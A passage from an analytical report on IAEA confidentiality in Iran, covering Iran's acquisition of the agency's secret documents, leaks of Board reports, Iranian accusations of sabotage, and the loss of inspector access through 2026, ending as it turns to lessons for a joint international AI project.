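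Iran's complaint about procedure was stronger. It said the agency had reported the neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian and the cylinders of uranium gas at Varamin to the Board without first asking Iran about either. But Iran had made the evidence harder to check. According to Albright and colleagues, it quickly razed part of the Marivan site after the agency first asked for access in 2019, and later demolished a control bunker that inspectors hadn't been able to enter. Iran blamed scrap-metal collectors for the first demolition.

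### Suppliers choose where the agency looks

Even accurate intelligence can give its supplier influence. The IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, writes that Israel released its information selectively and gradually, which kept up international pressure on Iran and repeatedly prompted the IAEA to investigate. Carnegie and Carson compare such information to water from a spigot that states can turn on and off. In *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), a chapter of their book, they acknowledge that secrecy gives informed states "a subtle form of influence".

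The review in Ethics & International Affairs cites the book's example of American intelligence leading the agency to scrutinise Iran more than Pakistan, which Washington treats as an ally. The comparison is weaker evidence of American influence than it seems, because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its agreements with the agency cover only particular plants and materials. The agency has no mandate to search the rest of the country, whatever intelligence Washington provides. South Korea would be a fairer test, because it is an American ally inside the treaty that also concealed some nuclear work.

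But the basic worry is sound, because few governments will report their friends. The agency can reject a forged document, as it did with the Niger papers, but it can't examine intelligence that a government withholds. Its own analysis of satellite pictures and other public sources helps, since no government controls all of those sources. In 2004 the agency asked to visit Lavisan-Shian after Albright's institute published satellite pictures of the site being cleared.

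Rauf and Kelley want the IAEA to borrow from the bodies that oversee the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Under those treaties, a state that suspects another of cheating must present its evidence to an executive council, and the accused state can respond. The council can then stop an inspection for chemical weapons or authorise one for a nuclear test. This would reduce the scope for private accusations, but there is little experience to judge it by, because no state requested such an inspection in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons ban and the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. An intelligence service might well withhold its evidence if it had to present it in front of a rival.

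Rauf and Kelley also want the agency to keep to the one-way rule and not tell intelligence services whether their information was right. But a state that supplied information and has a seat on the Board finds out anyway when the agency reports uranium at a site.

A more modest reform would be for the agency to put an allegation to the accused state without revealing who made it or how they knew. It could have asked Iran whether Varamin had held cylinders of uranium gas in 2003, and Iran could have answered before the Board read the conclusion. Such a question might still expose a source if only a few people knew the answer. A guilty state would also learn from it what to destroy, so inspectors would have to take their samples first.

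## How Iran obtained the IAEA's confidential documents

IAEA inspectors seldom tell a state everything they know before questioning it. Between 2004 and 2006, Iranian officials seem to have learned what the inspectors knew by reading the agency's own papers.

Norman and Rasmussen first reported in The Wall Street Journal on 25 May 2022 that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents (*Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes*, 2022). They had seen files from the archive that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018. According to these files, Iranian military and nuclear officials obtained confidential IAEA reports, wrote comments on them and discussed how to respond to the agency, including by falsifying company records and clearing sites before inspectors arrived. The officials said they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods". Six days after the article appeared,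 Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, published eight files of the documents (AFP, *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog*, 2022).

### What Iran had

Iran's Ministry of Intelligence sent 114 pages of secret IAEA documents, with a letter dated 3 May 2004, to the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, the chief of the general staff and the defence minister. MEMRI, a Washington group that translates Middle Eastern media, published part of the letter in *U.S.-Based Saudi Journalist Tweets Iranian Intelligence Ministry Document* (2022). Most of the subjects listed in the letter concern uranium conversion, the chemical processing that comes before enrichment. One is a summary of a report on a visit to Isfahan on 30 March. If the letter is genuine, Iran's leaders had the agency's account of that visit within five weeks.

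The file also contained reports on nuclear material that Iran had received from China, according to The Jerusalem Post, and a copy went to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who ran the weapons programme.

On 19 May the intelligence service circulated another internal IAEA report to prepare officials for an inspection at Arak three days later. Iran had a heavy-water project there, and heavy-water reactors produce plutonium. According to Ynet's *Iran used classified UN records to skirt scrutiny of nuclear program*, the report contained detailed satellite images of the site, evidence from public sources and 18 questions the IAEA planned to ask. Ali Shamkhani, then defence minister, was among those who received it.

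A third document, from 2006, was a translation of a "highly confidential" agency report on the Green Salt project, according to the Associated Press' *Israel says Iran spied on nuclear inspectors 2 decades ago* (2022). Green salt is uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate in making enriched uranium. The agency worried that the project would let Iran make nuclear fuel at a secret site.

### What it is worth to know the questions

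An official who doesn't know what prompted an inspector's question will find it hard to answer dishonestly. The inspector may have only a blurred photograph or may have talked to a defector, so a lie could be exposed on the spot, but the truth could give the agency something new. The officials preparing for Arak had three days to agree on answers to 18 questions, and they could see from the satellite images what the agency had seen. They could also guess from what was missing which subjects the agency hadn't noticed.

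Albright, a former inspector, told the Journal that Iran could admit what the agency already knew, volunteer what it would probably discover anyway, and hide the rest better. In a hypothetical case, a state is hiding ten things and the inspectors know about four. If the state has the inspectors' file, it can confess to exactly those four and look cooperative while keeping the other six hidden. Without the file, it risks denying something the inspectors already know or revealing something they don't.

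Iran's claim that saboteurs had contaminated Turquzabad shows the risk a state takes when it answers inspectors without having seen their file. Inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at a warehouse there, so in March 2022 the agency asked whether the cameras had filmed the saboteurs. Iran replied that it had installed them only after publicity about the site on 27 September 2018. But the IAEA (2025) said in its report of 31 May that it had photographs, some from Iranian media, showing the cameras there before then. The Permanent Mission of Iran denied that Iranian media had published such photographs and complained that the agency had never shown it one. If the agency is right, an Iranian official who had seen its photographs beforehand would have chosen a different explanation.

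### The company that closed too early

The best-documented cover story concerns the Gchine uranium mine. Iran said a civilian company had worked on the mine for its atomic energy organisation, but Iranian records showed that the company closed in December 2001. One document ordered officials to change the closing date to May 2003. In handwritten notes, an official warned that the IAEA would ask about this and added, "we must hurry". The change let Iran tell the IAEA that the company had done the work before 2003. The Journal's intelligence sources said the Defence Ministry had run the mine as part of a potential weapons programme.

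A senior official then pressed Fakhrizadeh for a "scenario" to explain why the company's records had changed. This request may be the note that Bennett quoted in the Israeli Prime Minister's Office's *PM Bennett on Iranian FM's remarks in Davos* (2022). In that note, the defence minister warns Fakhrizadeh that the agency will ask "sooner or later" and that they will need a "comprehensive cover story".

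In 2025 the agency concluded that Gchine had supplied the ore for the secret plant at Varamin, which supports the charge that the mine had a military purpose. But by then the agency also had the Israeli archive, so its conclusion is not fully independent of the documents that Bennett released.

It is less clear that Iran needed the agency's papers to invent the story. Bennett said Iran had used them to work out what the inspectors hoped to find. Yet "sooner or later" sounds more like a minister guessing what inspectors will ask than one who has seen their questions. Any competent official could foresee being asked who ran a uranium mine.

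Iran had good reason to clear at least two of the sites, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian, without any inside information. According to the IAEA, Iran cleared Varamin between January and May 2004, more than 15 years before the agency first asked about it. Demolition at Lavisan-Shian began in December 2003, seven months after the site had been publicly identified. The stolen papers probably helped Iran decide what to say more than what to hide.

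### How far to trust the documents

The Journal said it had obtained the documents from "a Middle East intelligence agency" in a country opposed to Iran's nuclear programme. Bennett's office then confirmed that they came from the archive Israel had seized, so the agency was presumably Israeli. Israel was trying to stop the United States and other powers from reviving the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Yoel Guzansky, an Iran specialist at an Israeli research institute, thought the leak was probably an attempt to influence Washington.

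Iran's foreign minister rejected the story at Davos, saying that "the Zionists are spreading lies, lots of lies", according to The Media Line. Tehran had long called the whole archive a fabrication. The Associated Press could not immediately authenticate the papers and noted that they did not appear to contain evidence that Iran was pursuing nuclear weapons.

Israel had a motive for publishing the documents and chose which pages the public saw, though its motive does not show that it forged anything. Bennett spoke of hundreds of pages, and the ones he held back might have shown that officials ignored the stolen reports or found them useless.

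Outsiders couldn't check the documents, but the IAEA could compare the ones it had written with its own files. A match would show that those reports were real, but not that Iran had held them, since a forger with access to IAEA reports could have added Persian notes and Iranian stamps. Such a forgery would have taken a lot of work, though, and inspectors found uranium after following up Israeli information, which makes it harder to dismiss the archive as an invention.

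### What the IAEA confirmed

Neither the IAEA nor Tehran immediately answered requests for comment when Bennett released the files, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel’s Bennett Releases Documents Iran Stole from UN Watchdog* (2022). The agency made its own finding three years later, in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/25, 31 May 2025). The Board had asked for a full account of Iran's cooperation, according to the report's introduction. The finding is a single sentence in the section on that subject.

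The agency wrote that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" the agency's "highly confidential documents". It added that this raised serious concerns about Iran's spirit of collaboration and could undermine safeguards in Iran. It did not say what the evidence was, how many documents Iran had, or when and how Iran got them.

The agency also didn't accuse Iran of breaking a specific rule by taking the documents. Elsewhere in the report, it said that Article 3 of Iran's safeguards agreement makes cooperation a legal duty. The confidentiality rules, however, mainly bind the agency and its staff, so the legal position of a state that steals papers without an employee's help is less clear. The United States, Britain, France and Germany were preparing a resolution to declare Iran in breach of its obligations, but they based it on other failings in the report.

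Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, discussed the finding at a press conference on 9 June (Reuters, carried by NDTV as *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*). He said the agency had determined "with all clarity" that its documents were "in the hands of Iranian authorities", which he called "bad". A reporter asked whether they were really Iranian documents that Israel had seized and passed to the agency. Grossi said no, adding that the agency received documents from member states and also made its own assessments.

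His answer rules out one misunderstanding but leaves open whether the agency learned of the theft from Israel. He also said the matter "dates to a few years ago", an odd description of papers from 2004. He may have meant when the agency worked out what had happened, since Israel seized the archive in 2018. Or he may have meant a later theft, which would be more worrying because it could have involved the investigation then still under way.

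Albright and colleagues wrote that the documents in the finding included questions for upcoming inspections. That detail matches the Arak report, but it isn't in the agency's sentence and may come from the 2022 story. The agency was probably referring to the same papers as the Journal, though it has not said so publicly.

In its formal answer of 3 June, Iran called the agency's language "slanderous" and complained that the agency had produced no "substantiated proof or document". Iran demanded that the agency withdraw the accusation and said the matter would stay on Iran's agenda until it did. The complaint about proof is fair as far as the public is concerned, because the agency asked readers to take its evidence on trust. But although Iran disputed much of the rest of the report in detail, it did not explain the papers, stamps and handwritten notes that Bennett had published.

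### Phones, laptops and an old server

In May 2011 diplomats in Vienna told reporters that the IAEA was investigating possible tampering with inspectors' mobile phones and laptops. Inspectors had left the equipment unattended during visits to Iran and later noticed signs that someone had interfered with it. The diplomats suspected Iranian officials of searching for confidential information. The agency did not publicly confirm the tampering or announce any changes in response.

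The 2012 theft is much better established, because the agency admitted it. That November a group calling itself Parastoo posted the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA, and urged them to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona. The agency said the details came from an old server it had shut down some time earlier, and that it had already taken steps to address a possible weakness in it. Amano did not believe the hackers had obtained safeguards information.

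The group's name is Persian and its demand suited Tehran, but neither proves that the Iranian government was behind it. A government that had broken into the agency to learn its plans would normally want to keep the break-in secret. The list could still have helped a spy decide which experts to approach or whose email to attack.

### How did the papers get out?

Nobody has publicly established how Iran obtained the reports of 2004 to 2006. Iran International's *Iran Obtained Secret IAEA Documents That Helped Hide Nuclear Information* (2022) reported that a major security breach was suspected but that the route was unclear, and the IAEA did not discuss it in 2025. "Intelligence methods" could mean a bribed employee, a diplomat, a burglary or a hacked computer, and an intelligence service would be unlikely to name its source in a letter to several ministries.

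In November 2022, Hussain Al-Gawi, a Saudi journalist in the United States, claimed on Twitter that ElBaradei's employees had leaked the files to Iran. He posted part of the letter of 3 May 2004, but that part doesn't identify a source, and he showed no other evidence. MEMRI repeated in its headline that the agency had leaked the files.

The documents included a summary of a visit and a list of questions for an inspection three days away. These look like working papers, which the agency would have had little reason to send to member states' missions in Vienna, so the leak seems more likely to have come from inside the agency or its computers than from a diplomat. Iran's intelligence service also circulated two batches within 16 days, and the first included an account of a visit made only weeks before. That suggests a source with continuing access, perhaps a disloyal employee or someone reading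 the agency's files from outside.

Iranian agents might also have copied papers that inspectors brought with them, much as the diplomats suspected in 2011. This could explain the questions about Arak if the inspectors had arrived in Iran by 19 May. It's a poorer explanation for 114 pages on several subjects, which an inspection team would have been unwise to carry around Iran.

The agency is in a much better position than outsiders to work out how Iran obtained the documents, because it can check who had access to each report. It may have found the answer and kept it secret, either to protect a source or because the answer was embarrassing. Its silence is a problem for governments that supply intelligence, because an internal report on Iran may contain the substance of their tips. Carnegie and Carson found that governments share more when the agency protects secrets well, but a government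 with a new tip about Iran cannot tell from the agency's publications whether it ever found the leak.

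## Iran's charge that IAEA information reached its enemies

While Iran's intelligence service was reading the IAEA's confidential papers, Iranian diplomats were complaining that the agency couldn't keep Iran's secrets. They have accused it of letting reports leak to the press, helping saboteurs and assassins find their targets, and working with Israel. Confidential reports do leak. There is very little public evidence for the other charges, though Iran's enemies could well have stolen or overheard some of what the agency knew. By December 2026 inspectors had lost access to almost all of Iran's nuclear sites, far more because of the Israeli and American bombing than because of any leak.

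### Confidential reports in the newspapers

Before each quarterly meeting of its Board of Governors, the IAEA issues a report on Iran marked "for official use only". Many more governments than the 35 on the Board can read it. The agency has about 180 members, and according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026), it sent them the February 2026 report. In 2026 the reports also went to the UN Security Council.

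Reporters often see the text of IAEA reports within hours. The agency circulated a report on 13 November 2026, and Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) quoted it the same day. The February report reached the press just as fast, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

An IAEA report can leak without being stolen. Each mission in Vienna can pass it to its capital, so a great many officials read it legitimately. A diplomat can let a reporter read it on a screen without handing over a copy, and diplomatic immunity prevents the agency from searching missions. The agency could try to trace leaks by giving each government slightly different wording, but reporters mostly publish figures and short quotations, which would probably be the same in every copy. Many governments also have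 a motive to leak. Western governments may want to put pressure on Iran, while governments friendly to Iran may want their own interpretation of a report to appear first.

Reuters reported from a confidential IAEA document that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges in its underground plant at Natanz. Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador in Vienna, threatened legal action over the leak, apparently in December 2020. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, he argued that the agency was mainly responsible for protecting its reports, and complained that they contained too much detail and that the system for distributing them was flawed.

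Iran is not known to have brought a case. It would have had to show that the agency was responsible, and the agency could have replied that a government entitled to read the report had leaked it. But Gharibabadi's complaint about distribution had some basis, because the exception in Iran's safeguards agreement lets the agency give specific information to the Board, not to every member state.

Gharibabadi's complaint about detail is more serious, because the reports normally become public anyway. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) is dated 4 June, and the Board lifted the restriction on it on 10 June. A leak therefore usually gives an enemy the information only about a week early. Iran's safeguards agreement allows the agency to publish summarised information about nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the state concerned agrees. Iran can reasonably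 argue that the reports go further than the agreement allows. The Board can answer that it needs the details to judge whether Iran is complying. In November 2025 it explicitly asked for the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium.

The leak of the agency's February 2026 report probably told the United States and Israel little, although its timing looks bad for the agency. On 27 February, news stories based on the report described Isfahan as a place where Iran had stored uranium close to bomb grade, and the two countries attacked Iran the next day. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) had already reported in October 2025 that Iran had probably moved the uranium to an underground facility there. The agency's evidence of activity at the tunnels came from commercial satellite pictures, and the attack would have taken more than a day to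 plan.

Iran has also accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, of revealing secrets himself. In an undated protest, probably from the spring of 2026, its mission in Vienna said that his remarks about where Iran kept nuclear material broke the safeguards agreement. IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* says that he had discussed the coordinates of nuclear facilities, but it quotes a much vaguer remark, that the uranium was "under the rubble or, in some cases, without rubble". That is too vague to guide an attack. It did reveal that some of the uranium had probably survived, which might encourage another attack. But in June President Trump said he knew exactly where the uranium was, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. If that was true, the United States didn't need Grossi's interviews to locate it.

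### The Parchin arrangement

A leak in August 2015 was a clearer failure of confidentiality because neither side had intended to publish the document. Iran and the IAEA were trying to settle old questions about weapons research so that the new nuclear deal could take effect. They had agreed privately on how to check Parchin, the military complex where the agency suspected explosives tests. The Associated Press saw a draft of the agreement and reported that Iranian technicians, not IAEA inspectors, would collect samples there. Opponents of the deal in the US Congress complained that Iran would be inspecting itself.

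Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, said he was disturbed by suggestions that he had handed the inspection over to Iran, and that he was legally obliged to keep the arrangement secret, as he was with hundreds of similar ones. He had already refused to show it to American senators. That September, Iranian technicians took the samples without inspectors present, though the agency said it had monitored the process and could vouch for the results.

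The source of the leak remains unknown. Far fewer people should have had this draft than a Board report, but Wendy Sherman, an American negotiator, told the Senate that she had seen provisional versions. The document had therefore reached at least one government besides Iran's, and the leak may not have come from the agency or Iran.

The leak embarrassed both sides but revealed little that would help anyone attack Parchin. Iran carried on with the arrangement, and the agency finished its assessment that December.

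### Killings and sabotage

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists whom Iran linked to its nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel. The last victim was Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a manager at the Natanz enrichment plant. About a week later, an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that the killers were strongly suspected of using UN sanctions lists and IAEA interviews with scientists. Iranian officials said that Ahmadi Roshan had met inspectors shortly before his death.

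That is weak evidence, because inspectors who visit a plant regularly will meet many of its managers. The evidence would be stronger if Iran had shown that the killers used information only the agency had, such as an address or a travel plan. Iran has not published any such proof.

The UN had openly named some of the targets. In March 2007 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who ran the weapons programme, and on Fereydoon Abbasi, another scientist. Fakhrizadeh's entry said that the IAEA had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. A bomb wounded Abbasi in 2010, and Israel killed him in June 2025. Fakhrizadeh was shot dead in November 2020, two years after Israel's prime minister named him on television while presenting the stolen archive. The IAEA's inquiries may have helped to make Fakhrizadeh well known, but this happened in public and did not require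 an inspector to leak information.

Public lists don't explain how anyone picked out Ahmadi Roshan, who was much less well known. An inspector could have mentioned him to an intelligence service, but so could an Iranian colleague. Iran's own courts have blamed Iranians for several such cases. Iran hanged Majid Jamali Fashi in 2012 for killing a physicist on Israel's behalf. In August 2025 it executed Rouzbeh Vadi for giving Israel information about a scientist who died in that summer's war. Iran's spying trials are secretive and some of the confessions may be false, but even the prosecutors said Israel had informants inside Iran.

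The charge about sabotage is equally vague. On 8 September 2026 Iran told the IAEA Board that breaches of confidentiality had disclosed sensitive information, which others had used for sabotage at nuclear facilities. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, does not name a facility, a date or a leaked document.

Abbasi had been more specific in 2012, when he headed Iran's atomic energy organisation. He told the IAEA's General Conference that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant on 17 August, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit early the next morning. He suggested that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. But saboteurs could have found power lines in open country without an inspector's help. An intelligence service might have wanted an inspector to look at the damage, but unannounced visits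 to Fordow were a normal part of the agency's work.

The leak that angered Gharibabadi revealed that Iran planned to move centrifuges to the underground plant at Natanz, which could have made the plant a more attractive target. An explosion cut off its power in April 2021. But to carry out the attack, the saboteurs also needed to know how the power supply worked and to get explosives near it. Iranian television soon named an Iranian suspect, who it said had fled the country.

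Theft or eavesdropping is more plausible than a conspiracy by inspectors. Iran obtained some of the agency's papers, and American officials listened to ElBaradei's calls, so Israel may well have read or overheard some of what the agency knew. If so, the agency protected Iran's secrets badly, but that would not mean it had taken sides. Nobody has publicly connected any stolen IAEA document to a killing or an act of sabotage.

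### Cameras, design papers and shoes

In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj damaged the IAEA's cameras there. Iran investigated whether the attackers had used the cameras and kept the agency from replacing them for months. Grossi called the suspicion absurd, but it was reasonable to check, because UNSCOM's camera system in Iraq had contained hidden antennas. In December 2021 the agency agreed to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera before it installed new ones, a chance Iraq never had with UNSCOM's relay towers. Iran then allowed the new cameras but kept the recordings.

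A mistake at Fordow gave Iran a more solid complaint. According to an IAEA report of September 2025, two inspectors who visited the plant on 14 May that year took some pages of its design information back to Vienna, when they should have left them in the agency's office at the site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran that it regretted the oversight. It acknowledged that the pages partly described the interior of the plant but said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran called this a breach of the safeguards agreement and barred both inspectors. The agency considered the ban unjustified, arguing that nobody had broken confidentiality.

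American aircraft bombed Fordow less than four weeks after the pages came back. Iran could reasonably ask whether anyone had copied the pages during the 12 days they were missing. But the United States knew about Fordow before it was publicly exposed in 2009, and the Pentagon said after the attack that one of its officers had studied the site for some 15 years. Copies of a few pages might have confirmed something, but they can't have been the basis of the plan. The agency's defence is also incomplete, because it is partly for the country that might be bombed to judge whether the pages were harmless.

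The claim about inspectors' shoes is much weaker. In July 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, told the Fars news agency that Iran had found spy chips in them. He is not known to have produced a chip, a photograph or an inspector's name. By the IAEA's account, when Iran barred the two inspectors that August, it objected to what they had done with the Fordow pages. If Iran had caught inspectors carrying spying equipment, it would have had a far better reason to bar them and a strong case to take to the IAEA Board. The claim may have come from a misunderstanding about an ordinary object or from a rumour.

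### The documents about Grossi

In June 2025 Iran announced that its intelligence service had obtained a huge collection of secret Israeli documents. On the night of 12 June, hours before Israel attacked, the Iranian outlet IranView24 published a first batch to show that Grossi had cooperated with Israel. Israel Hayom's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes two of the documents.

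One is a request by Israel's ambassador to the IAEA, Merav Zafary-Odiz, to meet Grossi and discuss "recent developments", which Iranian media thought meant an Iranian missile test. Grossi was then chairman of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' controls on nuclear exports, and did not yet run the IAEA. An ambassador had many ordinary reasons to meet him, and the request does not show what he told her, or even that he agreed to meet.

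The other is an email exchange between Zafary-Odiz and someone called Ali at an American university about taking part in a panel discussion. The Iranian outlet said Ali represented the IAEA but offered no evidence. Even if he did, inviting someone to a panel would not amount to secret cooperation.

Iranian state media also reported that the captured files proved the agency had given Israel the names of scientists who were later killed. Neither of these documents contains such names. Iran may be withholding better evidence to protect a source, but it was trying to persuade the world that Grossi was working with Israel, so it had a strong reason to publish its best documents first.

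Grossi said the Israeli material probably concerned Israel's Soreq nuclear research centre, which the agency inspects. Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and hardly neutral, but its main point is credible. The documents appear to show routine contact between an Israeli diplomat and other people, and Israel is a member of the IAEA.

### How the inspectors lost access

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had not explained the uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and Iranian officials see a direct connection. In September 2026 Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said that Grossi had made the agency part of a chain linking technical reports to war, according to RIA Novosti's *В МИД Ирана рассказали, во что Гросси превратил МАГАТЭ* (2026).

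Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, defends the agency's staff against this kind of charge. She points out that inspectors only report what they find. The Board, made up of governments, decides whether it amounts to a breach, and a finding of breach does not prove that a country has a secret weapons programme. She mentions reports that Israel timed its attack to follow the Board's resolution and used it as a justification. That is quite possible, but the resolution can't have caused the attack, since Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations in November 2024.

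When the bombing began, the agency stopped its inspections with Iran's agreement, and it withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* says the law halts all cooperation beyond what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires until the protection of Iran's facilities is assured.

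In August Iran proposed that the agency request each inspection of an undamaged site separately. For the bombed sites it offered only a report, to be followed by negotiations. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo. They did not publish the text, and Davenport noted that they described it differently. Grossi spoke of a clear understanding on how inspections would work, while Araghchi said the two sides would still have to discuss access.

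Britain, France and Germany had started a process that brought back UN sanctions on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement in response. Inspectors still returned to Iran, and Grossi told the Board on 19 November that they had visited many of the facilities the bombing had not hit (IAEA, 2025). The next day the Board demanded more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran said the arrangement was over.

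Early in 2026 the IAEA asked to visit the Isfahan tunnels, where it had seen regular traffic. Iran refused, writing that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it faced attack. Grossi attended two rounds of American-Iranian talks in Geneva in February, but the war that began on the 28th stopped inspections again.

In June it seemed that inspections might resume. Inspectors went to the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 1 to 3 June. On 10 June the Board voted to demand full access, with 21 countries in favour, according to Newsday. A week later the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But Iran says the United States broke the agreement three weeks later and resumed its attacks.

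On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The resolution's Western sponsors said they had put off this step several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

| Period | Where inspectors could go |
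|---|---|
| February 2021 to 12 June 2025 | Declared nuclear facilities, but not the workshops that made centrifuges |
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | Nowhere |
| 27 August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Bushehr and, by November, many other undamaged facilities, but no bombed ones |
| 28 February to early December 2026 | Bushehr only, in June and September |

### Was it distrust or the bombing?

Iran distrusted the agency and had reduced inspectors' access long before June 2025. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. It did so under a law that parliament passed within days of Fakhrizadeh's killing. Anger over his death probably helped the law pass, but the law demanded sanctions relief, not better protection of secrets.

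Years of suspicion had not closed Iran's declared nuclear facilities to inspectors. Inspectors were inside Fordow a month before the Americans bombed it, and Iran let them keep working even after accusing Grossi of serving Israel. A few days of bombing ended these inspections. Russia's ambassador to the agency made the same point in June 2026, when he blamed Washington for ruining cooperation that had continued until the bombing started.

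Iran also gives the bombing as its reason why inspectors could not return. Its statement to the Board on 9 September 2026, one day after it blamed leaks for sabotage, doesn't mention leaks. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argues that the attacks made safe access materially impossible, and that international law allows a state to suspend a treaty obligation it cannot perform. He also points out that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons.

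France, Germany, Britain and the United States disagreed. Their joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), said that no technical or nuclear safety problem now prevented inspectors from entering the bombed sites. That may be right about rubble and radiation, but it doesn't address Iran's fear of another attack. The statement would also have been more persuasive if the United States had not been threatening to bomb Iran again.

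Still, physical danger can't fully explain why Iran kept inspectors out of some sites. Iran let them into Bushehr on 1 June 2026, although it had reported several attacks on the site in March and April and the agency had seen a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5 per cent and holds few secrets. The sites that Iran kept closed included plants where inspectors might learn how much highly enriched uranium had survived and where it was.

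Iran's secrecy about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is even stronger evidence that it was protecting information as well as people. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is. In February 2026 it offered to examine the design information at an office in Tehran, so no inspector would have had to go near a bombed building. By September Iran still had not told the agency the location.

The bombing gave Iran a strong reason to do this. Under the earlier inequality, a state accepts inspection only if the benefit exceeds the chance of a leak multiplied by the loss it would cause. After June 2025 Iran had to rate both the chance and the loss much higher, because two governments had shown they would bomb its nuclear sites and would probably want to know what they had missed. The benefit had also fallen, since UN sanctions were back and cooperation had not prevented the attack.

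Iran's enemies could learn where its enriched uranium is without a leak. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. If Iran told inspectors where this uranium was, they would have to tell the agency's Board, which includes the United States and has asked for the locations. Herbert Kouts described the same problem after the attack on Osirak in 1981. The agency could reduce the problem by checking the uranium and reporting only the quantity, but the Board would have to withdraw its request for locations and trust the agency's word.

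An Iranian government that wanted to keep the uranium for a bomb would also let inspectors see a Russian-fuelled power plant, refuse to account for the uranium and cite the danger of another attack as the reason. The pattern of access therefore shows that Iran is guarding information about what survived, but not whether it does so because it fears another attack or because it wants a weapon.

By autumn 2026 Iran's accusations had become more personal. In September the spokesman of its atomic energy organisation said Iran did not trust Grossi, according to Haberler's *İran Atom Enerjisi Kurumu, UAEA Başkanı Grossi'yi "siyasi" davranmakla suçladı* (2026). In early November the organisation's head, Mohammad Eslami, told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect joined Iran's enemies and was passing them information. The IAEA did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's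 *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The reports of the interview mention no evidence. Inspectors had seen only Bushehr since the war began, so Grossi could have had little new information to pass on.

An American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme gave Iran a better reason to worry about leaks, since the reward could tempt an inspector as easily as an Iranian engineer. In a letter to the agency, Iran stressed that nobody should disclose or exploit what the agency knew. The offer also suggests that Washington still lacked information it wanted, which would be odd if Grossi had been handing over everything.

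Iran's main public demand, however, is political, and better protection of documents would not satisfy it. Eslami said on 29 November that the agency could not ask to inspect bombed sites until it condemned the attacks, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wants him to condemn the United States and Israel.

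In early December Eslami said that the agency had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reported that a few days earlier he had said Iran had no objection to readmitting inspectors to all its facilities, as before the war, and that keeping them out was a wartime security measure. If he meant it, Iran was willing to accept the leaks again once it no longer expected to be bombed.

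## What spying by member states would do to a joint AI project

Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war, and Iran risks sanctions when it turns them away. The members of a joint AI project would take part by choice, so a government that caught a partner stealing could leave, take its engineers with it and build its own AI. States have not yet built the most advanced AI together, so the best guides to what would happen are the proposals for doing so, the history of UNSCOM and the IAEA, and the experience of the outside evaluators who started work inside two American AI companies in late 2026.

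### What the proposals leave out

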